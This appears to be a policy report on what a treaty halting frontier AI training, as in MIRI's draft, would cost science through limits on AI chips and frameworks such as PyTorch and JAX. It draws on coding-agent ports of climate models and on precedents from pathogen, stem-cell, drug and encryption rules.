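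Governments nevertheless buy AI chips for supercomputers. The US Department of Energy's new Lux supercomputer, the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal, uses AMD's MI355X, which AMD sells mainly for AI (Roach 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). The second machine, Discovery, is to use a different AMD chip with much faster 64-bit arithmetic, so a large customer can still get such a chip made.

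Laboratories also compete with AI companies for hardware. Only 27 machines were new to the November 2026 list, the fewest ever, according to TOP500 (2026). Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links this to AI data centres taking the new hardware. Memory is also scarce. Android Authority reported in December 2026 that, by the market researcher IDC's estimate, AI orders and supply agreements take up about half of the available capacity, and prices have risen for everyone else.

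Shortages only partly explain the slower growth of supercomputing, which Morgan (2026), in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, attributes mainly to budgets. A laboratory that cannot afford new chips would gain from a halt to AI training only if prices fell.

### Would a halt free chips or stop them improving?

A halt would probably make chips easier to get at first. The chip time OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b would have trained the 2024 version of AIFS about 600 times. Five American cloud companies held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by the Russian publisher Open Systems (2026). Their chips could also be useful for simulations. Microsoft's Eagle, a cloud machine built from H100s, ranks seventh in the world in 64-bit arithmetic.

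However, much of this capacity would stay in use. The draft lets companies keep running existing chatbots, and demand for them could take up many of the chips no longer needed for training. Scientists would still have to pay for chips and electricity.

Over a longer period, the draft would limit scientists' hardware by restricting research on better AI chips and letting the United States and China cap annual production at a level that allows replacements and "modest expansion for approved applications". AI chips typically last only a few years, so laboratories would notice the lack of better ones at their next purchase, when they would be replacing old chips with new copies.

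LineShine is evidence that governments could keep improving scientific computers without AI chips. According to TOP500 (2026), it is the fastest machine in 64-bit arithmetic and on the sparse-equation test, and its small gain from mixed precision is consistent with its CPU-only design. It uses about 17% more electricity per calculation than El Capitan. But its processors are advanced chips that can train neural networks, so the authority might restrict research on better versions too.

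A long freeze on chip development would hurt weather and climate centres most, because halving the width of a model's cells takes about eight times as much computation. El Capitan draws about 30 megawatts, so without more efficient chips, a machine eight times as fast would draw about 240. The halt MIRI proposes could last for decades, long enough for these power demands to outweigh the benefit of an early surplus of chips, unless governments allowed and paid for better chips for simulation.

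## Could the frameworks be replaced, frozen or restricted in part?

Scientists could replace PyTorch and JAX, and AI coding agents greatly reduced the labor required in 2026. But almost any replacement that could train a weather model could also train a language model, so forcing scientists to switch would add little to a prohibition. Freezing the frameworks would do little harm at first, but more with each new generation of chips. Some parts of the frameworks matter much more to frontier training than to science, but a capable developer could rewrite those parts.

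### Moving to another framework

The best-documented move between frameworks is OpenFold, a copy of AlphaFold 2 in PyTorch. DeepMind had released the JAX program that makes predictions, but not the training program or the prepared training data. *OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team rebuilt all three. The project's repository dates from September 2021, two months after the AlphaFold 2 paper, according to Ecosyste.ms, a website that indexes open-source software. The OpenFold paper, which has 34 authors, came out in May 2024. The team spent part of the time between those dates running many experiments on how the network learns.

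OpenFold, the PyTorch version, does the same arithmetic as AlphaFold 2, so each program can load the other's parameters. Training OpenFold took about 50,000 GPU-hours, or seven weeks on the project's 44 A100s. On 90 protein domains from the 2022 CASP round, OpenFold averaged 73.8 out of 100 and AlphaFold 2 averaged 74.6, a difference well within the margin of error, according to *OpenProteinSet* (2023). OpenFold was three to five times faster on most proteins.

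AlphaFold 2's training data includes predictions by an earlier version of the network. OpenFold's developers used DeepMind's finished model to make the equivalent predictions because training their own first version would have cost too much. Some of their training runs also stalled at low accuracy for thousands of steps. The developers could not tell whether the cause was a bug in their code or a property of AlphaFold 2, though they later found a way to avoid the problem.

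Moving a finished model to another framework is much easier than reproducing its training. The protein design startup Escalante did its own translation of the structure predictor Boltz-2 from PyTorch to JAX, Kilaru reports, and could compare the new version's predictions with the original's.

Most scientists who left TensorFlow probably never translated much of their code. Researchers can start new projects in the new framework and keep the old one until their existing projects end. Eight years after PyTorch appeared, the NERSC computing centre still had half as many TensorFlow users as PyTorch users, and a framework ban would not give researchers that much time to switch.

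Theano, an early framework from the Montreal institute Mila, ended more abruptly. In September 2017 its developers announced that they would stop after version 1.0 and do only minimal maintenance for a year. Synced's *RIP Theano* (2017) attributes this to a lack of continuous support, which Google and Microsoft could give their own frameworks. In an online discussion, *Future of Theano*, users replied that the code was open and someone else could take it over. Three years later the developers of PyMC, a statistics package built on Theano, took over the code after abandoning an attempt to rebuild PyMC on TensorFlow. Their version, now called PyTensor, can pass its calculations to JAX when a user wants a GPU. A small group thus kept an old framework in use, partly by relying on a company's newer one.

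China has the strongest reason to build its own software, because US export controls have limited its access to NVIDIA's best chips since 2022. Baidu has a framework called PaddlePaddle, and Huawei has MindSpore. A Baidu team rebuilt AlphaFold 2 in PaddlePaddle in 2022 and trained it in about a week. But the controls don't cover PyTorch, which remains free to download, and Chinese developers still use it. ByteDance's Protenix runs on PyTorch, and the PyTorch Foundation (2025) lists a Huawei contribution that simulates an accelerator inside it. Huawei has also trained large language models on its own Ascend chips, so the Chinese alternatives are as general as the American ones.

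### How much coding agents help

Until recently, moving a large simulation to GPUs took specialists years, according to *An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model* (Koldunov, Cheedela and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used Anthropic's Claude Code, a program that lets a language model edit, run and test code, to translate the ocean model FESOM2 from Fortran. The agent first rewrote 74,000 lines in C, then converted the C to C++ with Kokkos, the library used by the atmosphere model SCREAM. The project's records show changes to the C version on ten days and to the Kokkos version on seven.

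Over five simulated years, the sea surface temperature in the C version typically differed from the original's by 0.006 degrees. The first GPU version was 3.8 times slower than an ordinary node, because it kept copying data between the processor and the GPU. After the agent fixed this and reorganised the main calculations, a node with four A100s ran high-resolution simulations 1.6 to 3.7 times faster than an ordinary node. Getting the program to run on three other supercomputers, including one with AMD chips, took less than a day each.

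A team in Japan did the same for the climate model NICAM, which already ran on NVIDIA GPUs in Fortran. Ren, Shimokawabe and Yashiro (2026) report in *Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent* that Claude Code turned about 140,000 lines of Fortran into 35,000 lines of C++, partly by leaving out options that the chosen configuration doesn't use. On the same NVIDIA chip, the C++ version finished a test run in 47 seconds, compared with 81 seconds for the Fortran version.

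| Program | Task | Recorded effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFold | Rebuild AlphaFold 2 in PyTorch, with training code and data | 34 authors, under three years, 50,000 GPU-hours | Same accuracy, faster predictions |
| FESOM2 | Fortran to C++, with an agent | 17 days with code changes | Works on NVIDIA and AMD chips, some parts missing |
| NICAM | Fortran to C++, with an agent | 23 active days, 797 human instructions, about $5,600 of model use at list prices | 1.7 times as fast on the same chip |

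The NICAM figures leave out much of the human work. Ren and colleagues did not record their hours, and the count omits days spent only on review. If each instruction took 15 minutes, including reading the agent's work, the total would be about 200 hours, or five working weeks. The researchers say the agent wrote code faster than they could check it. NICAM's source code was unusually tidy, which helped.

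Some of the errors were hard to find. In the NICAM port, every physics routine passed its own test, but the complete model gave the wrong heat radiation at the surface. The new program lacked the code that calculates the surface temperature at the start of a run. This didn't show up in the tests because they used the correct temperature from the original model. In FESOM2, the agent used 0.000000001 for a stabilising constant that should have been 0.1. The simulation looked fine in short tests but became unstable in the Arctic after about 110 simulated days.

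Koldunov's first attempt at the port failed because the agent kept trying to improve the equations. The second time, the team made it translate line by line. The port still lacks some features needed for production use, including the ability to save a run and restart it. Ren and colleagues compared 100 simulations from each version of NICAM and found the same statistical spread. However, each simulation covered only ten days, which is too short to reveal slow drift in a climate simulation.

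*ORB5X* (Sadr, Lanti and colleagues, 2026) describes how several AI agents translated the fusion plasma code ORB5 from Fortran to C++. In the first tests, the new code's results matched the original's almost to the limit of the computer's precision. Some of the agents used language models, including gpt-oss-120b, that ran on the team's own cluster. These models ran in Ollama, which does not need PyTorch, so scientists could keep using them under a halt on training, and even under a framework ban that exempted inference engines.

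### Replacements that are not frameworks

The three Fortran ports did not need derivatives, but a replacement for PyTorch would. An agent could write the derivatives by hand for a particular network, and they are easy to test by changing a weight slightly and recomputing the loss. In the small neural network at the start of this report, the slope of the loss for the first output weight was −4. Raising that weight from 1 to 1.001 lowers the loss from 4 to about 3.996, and dividing the change of −0.004 by the step of 0.001 gives −4 again.

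However, every change to the network's design needs new derivatives. A weather service that retrains the same model for years could tolerate this, but it would be a serious burden for researchers who try a new design every week, even with an agent's help.

Language model developers could use the same method. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published llm.c, a program in C and CUDA with hand-written derivatives, and used it to train a copy of GPT-2, OpenAI's 1.6-billion-parameter language model from 2019, in a day on eight H100 GPUs.

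| Alternative | Derivatives | Use in science | Could it train a language model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julia, a language for numerical work | Automatic, through add-on packages | Oceananigans, an ocean model that runs on GPUs | Yes, though it has fewer tools for very large runs |
| C++ with Kokkos | By hand or with separate tools | SCREAM and the new FESOM2 and NICAM | Yes, with more programming |
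| Fortran | Tools such as Tapenade write a second program | Most weather and climate models | Yes in principle, but slowly and with much more work |
| A program for one task | By hand | GPUMD, for forces between atoms | Not without rewriting most of it |

Julia is the closest substitute, since it offers arrays, GPU support and automatic differentiation in one language. A law that defined frameworks by what they do would therefore also cover Julia's machine learning packages, while a law that named only PyTorch and JAX would let AI companies switch to Julia too. Only programs written for one task could serve science without also serving language models, and each field would need its own. GPUMD's developers wrote such a program for materials simulation, but a program flexible enough for new kinds of networks would itself be a framework.

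Scientists who write their programs with ΦML, the library by Holl and Thuerey, can already switch between frameworks. That would protect them if a government restricted one framework, but not if it restricted them all.

### Why a frozen framework stops working

A framework has to match the software and hardware around it, and these keep changing. PyTorch's kernels come compiled for particular generations of chips. When NVIDIA's Blackwell chips arrived, PyTorch 2.6 had no kernels for them, and users had to wait for version 2.7 in April 2025. Under a freeze at version 2.6, a laboratory that bought a B200 would have had a chip its framework could not use. Its staff might have managed to recompile the old source code with NVIDIA's newer tools, but the law would have to specify whether recompiling counts as development.

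The layers above the chip change too. Python gets a new version every year, and its developers support each one for five years. PyTorch's ready-made packages work only with the Python versions they were compiled for. A laboratory could keep old versions of the operating system, Python and PyTorch in a container, but the container would still need a driver that works with the chip.

Security is another problem. In April 2025 PyTorch's developers disclosed that a malicious model file could take control of a computer that loaded it, even in the mode meant to be safe. Version 2.6 fixed this. Hospitals that run PyTorch inside a medical product would need such fixes even if they never trained a model.

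TensorFlow 1 suggests how long a frozen framework would keep working on new chips. Google published the final 1.x version in October 2019, and its standard packages did not support the chips that NVIDIA launched the next year. NVIDIA therefore maintained its own version for several years for customers who had not moved to TensorFlow 2. A development freeze would forbid this work unless it made an exception for maintenance.

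Classical codes can have the same problem when they depend on one company's software. Sadr and colleagues say they translated ORB5 partly because its reliance on the Fortran support in NVIDIA's compiler made it hard to move to new machines and expensive to run.

A freeze would therefore do little harm in its first year or two. The harm would become noticeable when laboratories replaced their chips, typically after about five years. If MIRI's draft treaty also stopped chip improvements, the harm would come more slowly, because new copies of old chips would still work with old software.

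### Who pays for PyTorch and JAX

Most of PyTorch's senior maintainers have worked for Meta, which handed the project to the PyTorch Foundation in September 2022. The foundation's first board members came from AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Hugging Face, IBM, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, according to *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The foundation pays for expenses such as hosting and events, while the member companies employ engineers who write much of the code.

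The companies also supply the computers that test each change on many kinds of chips. The PyTorch Foundation says this testing "would not be sustainable" without its members and partners, and names Meta, AWS, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA as contributors. The foundation reports that developers made 4,415 changes to PyTorch in the second quarter of 2026, or almost 50 a day.

A halt on frontier training would probably end some of this funding, but not all of it. Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022) calls PyTorch the company's main framework for both products and research, and Meta would still need software to rank posts and choose advertisements. *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (2024) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said the company benefits from outsiders'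 improvements. Chipmakers would still want PyTorch to run on the chips they sell.

JAX is more exposed because it depends mainly on Google and has no independent foundation. Google uses JAX to train its Gemini models. Under a halt, Google would still run existing models and train narrow ones, but it would have less reason to pay for improvements that outside scientists use.

Governments could pay for maintenance themselves. Hiring 100 engineers at $300,000 a year each, including overheads, would cost $30 million a year, which is 3% of the price of the US Department of Energy's $1 billion deal for two supercomputers. Governments would also have to pay for test machines. The engineers could keep the existing functions working on new chips only if the law let them write new kernels, and they would not match the companies' pace of improvement.

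### Restricting only some parts

If only some components were controlled, the main candidates would be the libraries for training on many machines, fast attention kernels, low-precision arithmetic and compilers. Scientists use all four, but they depend on some much more than others.

Libraries for training on many machines differ in what they split up, and the difference matters for science. In ordinary parallel training, each chip stores, for every parameter, a derivative and two running averages that the update rule needs. At four bytes per number, these take up 12 bytes per parameter. OpenFold used a form of ZeRO, a method from Microsoft's DeepSpeed library, that stores only a share of these numbers on each chip.

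AlphaFold 2 has about 93 million parameters, so ZeRO saved OpenFold about 1.1 GB on chips with 40 GB of memory. The team could probably have managed without it. For gpt-oss-120b, the same data takes up 1,400 GB, while an H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a language model that size cannot be trained without something like ZeRO.

The weather model AIFS also needs several chips, but because of its input rather than its parameters. It has a modest number of parameters but covers the whole globe at once, so its developers split the map and the calculations on it. Simulations of very large groups of atoms have the same difficulty. A rule that covered only the splitting of parameters would spare most scientific models, though not giant protein and DNA models such as ESM3 and Evo 2. A rule that covered all multi-chip software would harm far more research. It would cover NVIDIA's communication library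 NCCL and the training library Horovod, which E4S's *AI & Machine Learning* includes in a collection of software for scientific supercomputers.

Fast attention kernels are much harder to separate. In AlphaFold 2, some attention steps compare every pair of amino acids with a third. A protein complex of 4,000 amino acids therefore needs 64 billion weights, which take up 128 GB at 16 bits each, more than an A100 can hold. OpenFold calculates the weights a slice at a time and discards each slice after use, so it can handle complexes of more than 4,000 amino acids on one A100, while AlphaFold 2's own program ran out of memory beyond 2,500. According to OpenFold's documentation, its special attention kernels use a fifth of the memory of PyTorch's standard ones. Controlling such kernels would limit the size of the proteins that biologists can study on one chip.

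Low-precision arithmetic is also common in science. OpenFold has a 16-bit training mode for older chips such as NVIDIA's V100. Koldunov and colleagues call lower precision the largest unused way to speed up their ocean model, and report that it accounts for much of the GPU speed-up of the weather model ICON. Training with 8-bit numbers is less common in science, so banning it would do little damage there. But AI companies could go back to 16 bits, which roughly doubles the computing time on an H100.

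Compilers matter most to people who write simulations in a framework, because merging many small calculations saves them a lot of time. In the NICAM port, merging neighbouring calculations by hand cut the time for surface and turbulence physics from 58.8 to 28.5 milliseconds per step, but made the code harder to maintain. JAX's compiler, XLA, merges calculations automatically. Escalante relies on it to combine a dozen protein models into one fast program, and *Evaluating LLMs for Translating Legacy Fortran Atmospheric Physics to GPU-Accelerated JAX* (2026) tests whether language models can translate old weather code to JAX so that it runs on GPUs. Without XLA, the fusion simulator TORAX and the hybrid weather model NeuralGCM would be much slower.

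| Component | Scientific users | Harm to science from control | Effect on frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting parameters over many chips | ESM3, Evo 2, OpenFold (optional) | Small, except for the largest biology models | Large until developers write their own |
| Splitting one large input over many chips | AIFS, large simulations of atoms | Large | Moderate |
| Fast attention kernels | OpenFold, OpenDDE | Large for proteins | Moderate, since slower kernels still work |
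| 16-bit arithmetic | Most trained scientific models | Large | Large |
| 8-bit training | Few | Small | About a twofold slowdown |
| Compilers | TORAX, NeuralGCM, Escalante | Large for simulations written in JAX | Moderate, since developers can tune kernels by hand |

Only parameter splitting and 8-bit training could be controlled with little harm to science, and neither control would hold back a determined company for long. The methods for splitting a model are public, many copies of the code already exist, and any company able to train a frontier model has engineers who can write their own version. Coding agents speed up that work. The controls would mostly affect groups without such engineers, including university laboratories.

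### The prohibition advocates' answer

Supporters of MIRI's draft can argue that its limits on scale and research make control of the frameworks unnecessary. The draft already restricts computing power and new algorithms, which Scher and colleagues regard as the two sources of AI progress, and an old copy of PyTorch provides neither. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as one example of an agreement, so other agreements could set different limits.

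Chips and researchers are also much easier to watch than software. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processor chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that millions or tens of millions of people have basic AI skills. An authority could plausibly keep track of 5,000 people, but a framework ban would have to be enforced on the millions with basic skills, who can copy PyTorch in minutes.

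This is a good argument against controlling frameworks, but it depends on the research restrictions working. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of normal progress. If someone secretly found another such method, a cluster just below the inspection threshold would become much more dangerous. Even then, a framework ban would be poor protection, because one programmer has already written a language model trainer without a framework.

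Coding agents make the research restrictions harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing AI systems did not clearly seem able to advance superintelligence much by doing research themselves. They also warned that once systems could automate much of AI development, governments would have to control how people use them as well as how companies train them. An agent that can rewrite a climate model in a few weeks can also tune a training program, and the two tasks look much alike to anyone monitoring them. If governments responded by restricting coding agents, climate scientists would lose the help that made it practical to port their own models.

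## What happened to permitted research under earlier restrictions?

Governments have restricted dangerous tools before while trying to spare legitimate research. In the best-measured cases, the research continued but became slower or more expensive. Two of these cases are the American rules on dangerous pathogens that followed the anthrax letters of 2001 and the limits on federal money for embryonic stem cell research that President George W. Bush announced the same year. In both, researchers compared the restricted field with a similar unrestricted one. The evidence on illegal drugs, encryption and computer chips is weaker, but encryption is the closest parallel to a restriction on software.

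### Dangerous pathogens

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, who had microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a culture collection. No law barred him from owning them, so prosecutors could convict him only of wire fraud, as Morse (2015) recounts in *Pathogen Security*. The government then drew up a list of dangerous germs and toxins, called select agents, and required laboratories that shipped or received them to register.

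The anthrax letters killed five people, and investigators found that the government had no complete list of the laboratories that held the bacteria. Two laws, passed in 2001 and 2002, extended registration to everyone who possessed a select agent and required background checks and security measures. By the end of 2012 the scheme covered 13,171 people and more than 400 facilities. It did not forbid research, and Congress had said in 1996 that select agents must stay available for legitimate science.

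In a 2010 paper, Dias and colleagues tried to measure what the rules cost. They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola, excluding those the rules would not affect, such as review articles, and compared the totals with US research funding from two grant databases. They did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that is not a select agent. The table gives their averages, as Morse reports them, and the cost per paper calculated from them.

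| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper before | Cost per paper after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 | 1.5-fold |

The rules can't explain the whole increase, because *Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive. If anthrax and Ebola papers would have become 1.5 times as expensive without the rules, the remaining increase is about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

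Even these figures probably overstate the effect. Morse objects that Dias and colleagues did not consider what kind of research the money funded. Animal experiments in high-security laboratories cost far more than work in a dish, and laboratory animals became more expensive. Funding also rose steeply after 2001. A new group may spend its first grant on equipment and training, and a vaccine project may produce few papers. Morse helped design the original rules and works for the agency that helps run them, so he is not a neutral critic, but his objections are reasonable. Dias and colleagues also acknowledged that their data were soft.

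Anthrax and Ebola are both subject to the strictest controls, so the gap between them is a further reason for caution. One possible explanation is that Ebola laboratories already had very tight security and had less to add. *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, 2018), which drew on discussions with affected researchers, companies and public laboratories, found that institutions already meeting the new standard paid little or nothing when the government tightened the rules in 2012.

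The field published markedly more papers per year after 2002, and more institutions took part. New scientists joined, though many did not stay. American collaboration with foreign groups declined in anthrax research but not in Ebola research.

### Where the money and time went

Some of the cost was physical security. Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reports that the government expected each institution to spend between $23,400 and $730,400 in the first year. Berger and colleagues add that maintaining the equipment costs about as much as buying it. Many universities and public health laboratories gave up their registration, and some drug companies began paying contractors to do the work.

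Delay was harder to budget for. A background check takes one to a few months for an American and can take much longer for a foreigner. Until it is finished, a new employee can do little or no work with select agents, while the grant that pays their salary runs out. Some laboratories therefore stopped hiring foreigners, and others cut their programmes for visiting scientists. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said in Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that clearance to enter a high-security laboratory took about a month in 1998 and six to nine months by 2010. The Army had added its own rules, so civilian laboratories may have had shorter waits.

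The government was not ready either. Perkel reported in *'Select agent' clearances delayed* that shortly before the deadline for full compliance, officials had finished only about half of the inspections. At the University of Arizona, clearance problems halted research on Valley fever, a lung disease that was spreading in the state, Wilkie reported in *Select-Agent Security Clearance Stymies Research*. The fungus that causes Valley fever is no longer on the select agent list.

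Berger and colleagues spoke to a limited number of people and could not estimate how common each problem was. They also note that most earlier studies did not separate the effects of the rules from those of changes in research funding.

In a survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents. Laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010, though nobody knows how many there would have been without the rules. The scheme refused access to 18 people in 2024 (Federal Select Agent Program, 2025), so nearly everyone who waits for clearance eventually gets it.

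Like the pathogen rules, a licence for PyTorch would require officials to check many harmless people to find a few dangerous ones. It would cost less per project because it would need no guards or cameras, but it would cover millions of users instead of 13,171, and most of them would have no compliance office. A surge of federal money also helped the pathogen laboratories pay for their security, and weather services and hospitals could not count on similar funding.

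Control over frameworks would also be weaker than control over select agents. Morse concedes that anyone with some microbiological training can isolate many of these agents from nature, and copying a framework takes no training.

### Embryonic stem cells

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. Biologists first isolated them in 1998, and the research was controversial because the cells came from embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal grants for work on existing cell lines (self-renewing cultures) but not on new ones. Researchers could still use private or state money for either. The policy was in one sense a relaxation, because the government had never paid for such research before. But scientists had expected more, and most of the approved lines were contaminated with mouse cells.

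Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated the policy's effect on American research. They took 16 important early papers on these cells and counted how many American and foreign papers cited them each year. For comparison, they used 51 papers on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. It was also a 1998 breakthrough and had spread abroad at a similar rate until 2001. Laboratories could not easily switch between the two fields.

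The comparison group matters because American science was already declining relative to other countries. Suppose there was one American paper for every foreign one in both fields before 2001, and that the ratio later fell to 0.75 for RNA interference and 0.5 for stem cells. The general decline would explain a fall to 0.75 in both fields, so the policy would have reduced American stem cell research by a third, from 0.75 to 0.5.

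| Period | American stem cell research compared with the expected level |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59% lower |
| 2004–2007 | 29% lower |

By 2007 the shortfall was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

The drop in 2001 came surprisingly early, since Bush announced the policy in August and papers take six months to a year to appear. Furman and colleagues attribute it to uncertainty after the presidential election, when the new administration put stem cell grant applications on hold, but they can't fully separate this effect from the policy's. When they instead used ordinary papers from the same journals as the comparison group, they found a similar drop and recovery. When they used other kinds of stem cell research, the American shortfall was clear only in 2002 and 2003, but that field is a poor comparison because laboratories could move into it to avoid the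 limits.

The 25 leading American universities returned almost to the expected level after 2003, while other American institutions recovered only in part. Rich universities could raise private money. The Harvard Stem Cell Institute, founded in 2004, had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. It kept this work physically separate from anything that federal grants paid for, which few universities could afford to do. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said he was limiting his effort in the field because it took time and resources from other work, according to The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*.

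American researchers also got around the limits by collaborating with foreign scientists. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind in 2001 but not afterwards, while papers with only American authors were affected more. State governments promised money, but little of it had arrived when the recovery began.

If one country restricted frameworks, its scientists could probably respond in the same way and more easily, since a biologist in Boston can log in to a computer in Singapore. But the stem cell policy only withheld money. A ban on using a framework would also apply to privately funded work, and an international treaty could prevent scientists from using frameworks through other countries. Rich universities would probably keep their advantage, because they could best afford lawyers and staff to handle licences.

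### Illegal drugs

American law puts drugs such as heroin, LSD and cannabis in Schedule I, its strictest category. Scientists may study them with a licence from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The annual fee was only $296 in 2023, but approval took an average of 95 days after the DEA received a complete application, according to the R Street Institute (2023). A researcher may also need other approvals and a supplier licensed to make the drug. The think tank's *Safer Solutions* argues that these steps together are a burden, even if each is manageable alone.

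The Transmitter reports in *What Trump's psychedelics executive order means for basic neuroscience* that about 900 researchers hold a Schedule I licence, compared with nearly 8,700 who may study the less restricted drugs in Schedules II to V. Scientists may find the other drugs more useful, so the gap doesn't measure lost research. But Alex Kwan, a Cornell engineer who studies psilocybin, says the licensing process puts colleagues off. Researchers who are put off applying don't appear in statistics on refusals or waiting times.

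A framework licence could discourage people in the same way. A chemist who only wants to try a learned potential for a week might not bother to apply. It would also affect many more people, since the NERSC computing centre alone has more PyTorch users than the whole country has Schedule I licence holders.

### Encryption

Until the end of 1996 the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. Putting the code on the internet could count as an export, because foreigners could download it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. Officials told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled the next year that source code is speech protected by the US Constitution. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the email encryption program PGP, spent about three years under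 criminal investigation before prosecutors dropped the case.

We can't estimate from these individual cases how much research the rules prevented, but the cases do show that the rules contained software poorly. PGP spread abroad within months of its release in 1991. Printed books were exempt, so PGP's supporters published the source code in print, and volunteers in Europe scanned a later version back into a computer. In Australia, Eric Young wrote a free encryption library that became the basis of OpenSSL, which web servers around the world now use. American companies meanwhile sold deliberately weakened products to foreign customers.

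In 2000 the US government let people publish open-source encryption code without a licence, provided that they notified officials. PyTorch is open-source too, so the encryption rules are the nearest precedent for controlling it. A skilled programmer could write a useful encryption program alone and leave it unchanged for years, but a framework needs constant maintenance, which a restriction could stop even if it failed to remove existing copies.

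### Chips for Chinese universities

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, with no general exemption for universities. Experts expected the restrictions to seriously harm Chinese civilian science, Science|Business reported in *US chip embargos threaten Chinese civilian science* (2023). Yiran Chen, a computer engineer, later said the controls had "dramatically limited" China's progress in training AI models, according to *US ban stifles China's AI progress*.

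Publication counts show no collapse in Chinese research. Authors based in China led 40% of the articles that the Association for Computing Machinery, a large computer science society, published in 2025, twice the 2020 share (*The AI Science Separation*, The Wire China, 2026). Tsinghua University had more authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference than any other institution (*Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, KrASIA). Chinese universities also lead research on chip design and manufacture (*Chinese universities are dominating global research on chips, US report says*, The Star, 2025).

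These counts can't show how much the controls held back Chinese research, because nobody knows how fast it would have grown with better chips. A laboratory can also keep publishing by choosing topics that need less computing, which a count of papers would miss. Joint AI research by Chinese and American scientists peaked in 2019, three years before the controls, so the controls can't have started that decline. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) have a better estimate for a different policy, the 2018 China Initiative, which made American collaboration with China harder. They estimate that it reduced the yearly citations of affected Chinese researchers by 6%, compared with colleagues who had worked with Europeans.

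Chips can't be copied like software, and the controls left PyTorch alone, so this case resembles a scale limit more than a framework ban.

### Automatic exemptions and applied-for exemptions

An automatic exemption takes effect as soon as the work fits a definition, without the researcher having to ask anyone. An exemption that requires an application takes effect only after an official agrees. Under a notification rule, the researcher has to inform the government but doesn't have to wait for a decision.

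| Restriction | How researchers get permission | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Select agents | Registration, with a background check on each person | One to a few months for Americans, often longer for foreigners |
| Stem cells, 2001 | Automatic for private or state money | None, but federally funded work had to stay separate |
| Schedule I drugs | A licence from the DEA | About three months, sometimes up to a year |
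| Encryption code, from 2000 | Notification | None |
| Chips for China, 2022 | A licence that officials normally refused | Usually no permission at all |

MIRI's draft treaty uses both main kinds, automatic for small training runs and applied-for above that.

An automatic exemption can still take work to prove. The select-agent rules have always exempted dead samples, but in 2017 the government began to require evidence that a laboratory's method of killing the germs worked. Berger and colleagues found that laboratories had to repeat experiments to produce records for inspectors, although the rule did not explicitly require them to. They also point out that a committee looking for dangerous projects has to review harmless projects too, so counting only the restricted projects understates the paperwork.

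A framework exemption for science would have a similar problem. A stem cell laboratory could separate privately funded cells from federally funded ones by buying a second set of equipment, but a university group that trains protein models and also studies language models may use the same code, chips and students for both kinds of work. To claim the exemption, the group would have to keep records of what each run was for.

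Congress has tried to replace some drug licences with notification. The HALT Fentanyl Act of 2025 lets some researchers with an FDA-approved trial application notify the DEA instead of registering in full (BrainFutures, *Reforming Outdated Barriers to Research on Mental Health and Addiction Treatment*). But the attorney general missed the 16 January 2026 deadline for publishing the interim rules, according to Marijuana Moment (2026). Until an agency writes such rules, researchers can't be sure how to use an exemption that is already law.

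## What would restricting the frameworks cost permitted research?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what science would lose if governments restricted PyTorch and JAX. Economists have estimated the value of some of what science produces, such as weather forecasts and biological databases. Combining those values with explicit guesses suggests that a framework ban would cost the five scientific fields about $34 billion over ten years, and a scale limit like the one in MIRI's draft treaty about $4 billion. Either figure could be several times too high or too low.

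Neither figure includes the loss of general AI assistants, such as chatbots and coding agents. Scientists would miss any that disappeared, but that loss would come from halting frontier AI and could happen even if every framework stayed legal.

### Why the best-known software valuation doesn't fit

In 2024 Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou of Harvard Business School valued the most widely used open-source software in two ways. Rewriting every package once would cost $4.15 billion. If every company had to rewrite every package it uses, the total would be $8.8 trillion, according to Nagle's summary in *Questioning the value of open source software*. For comparison, the world spent about $3.4 trillion on software in 2020, according to The Decoder's *Open source and nearly 3000 developers are the digital foundation*.

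The larger number, which economists call the demand-side value, would greatly overstate the damage from a framework ban. Suppose 1,000 laboratories use a program that costs $1 million to write, and the program vanishes. One laboratory would rewrite it for $1 million and share it, but the demand-side method counts 1,000 separate rewrites, or $1 billion. The larger number also covers all kinds of popular open-source software, of which deep learning frameworks are only a small part.

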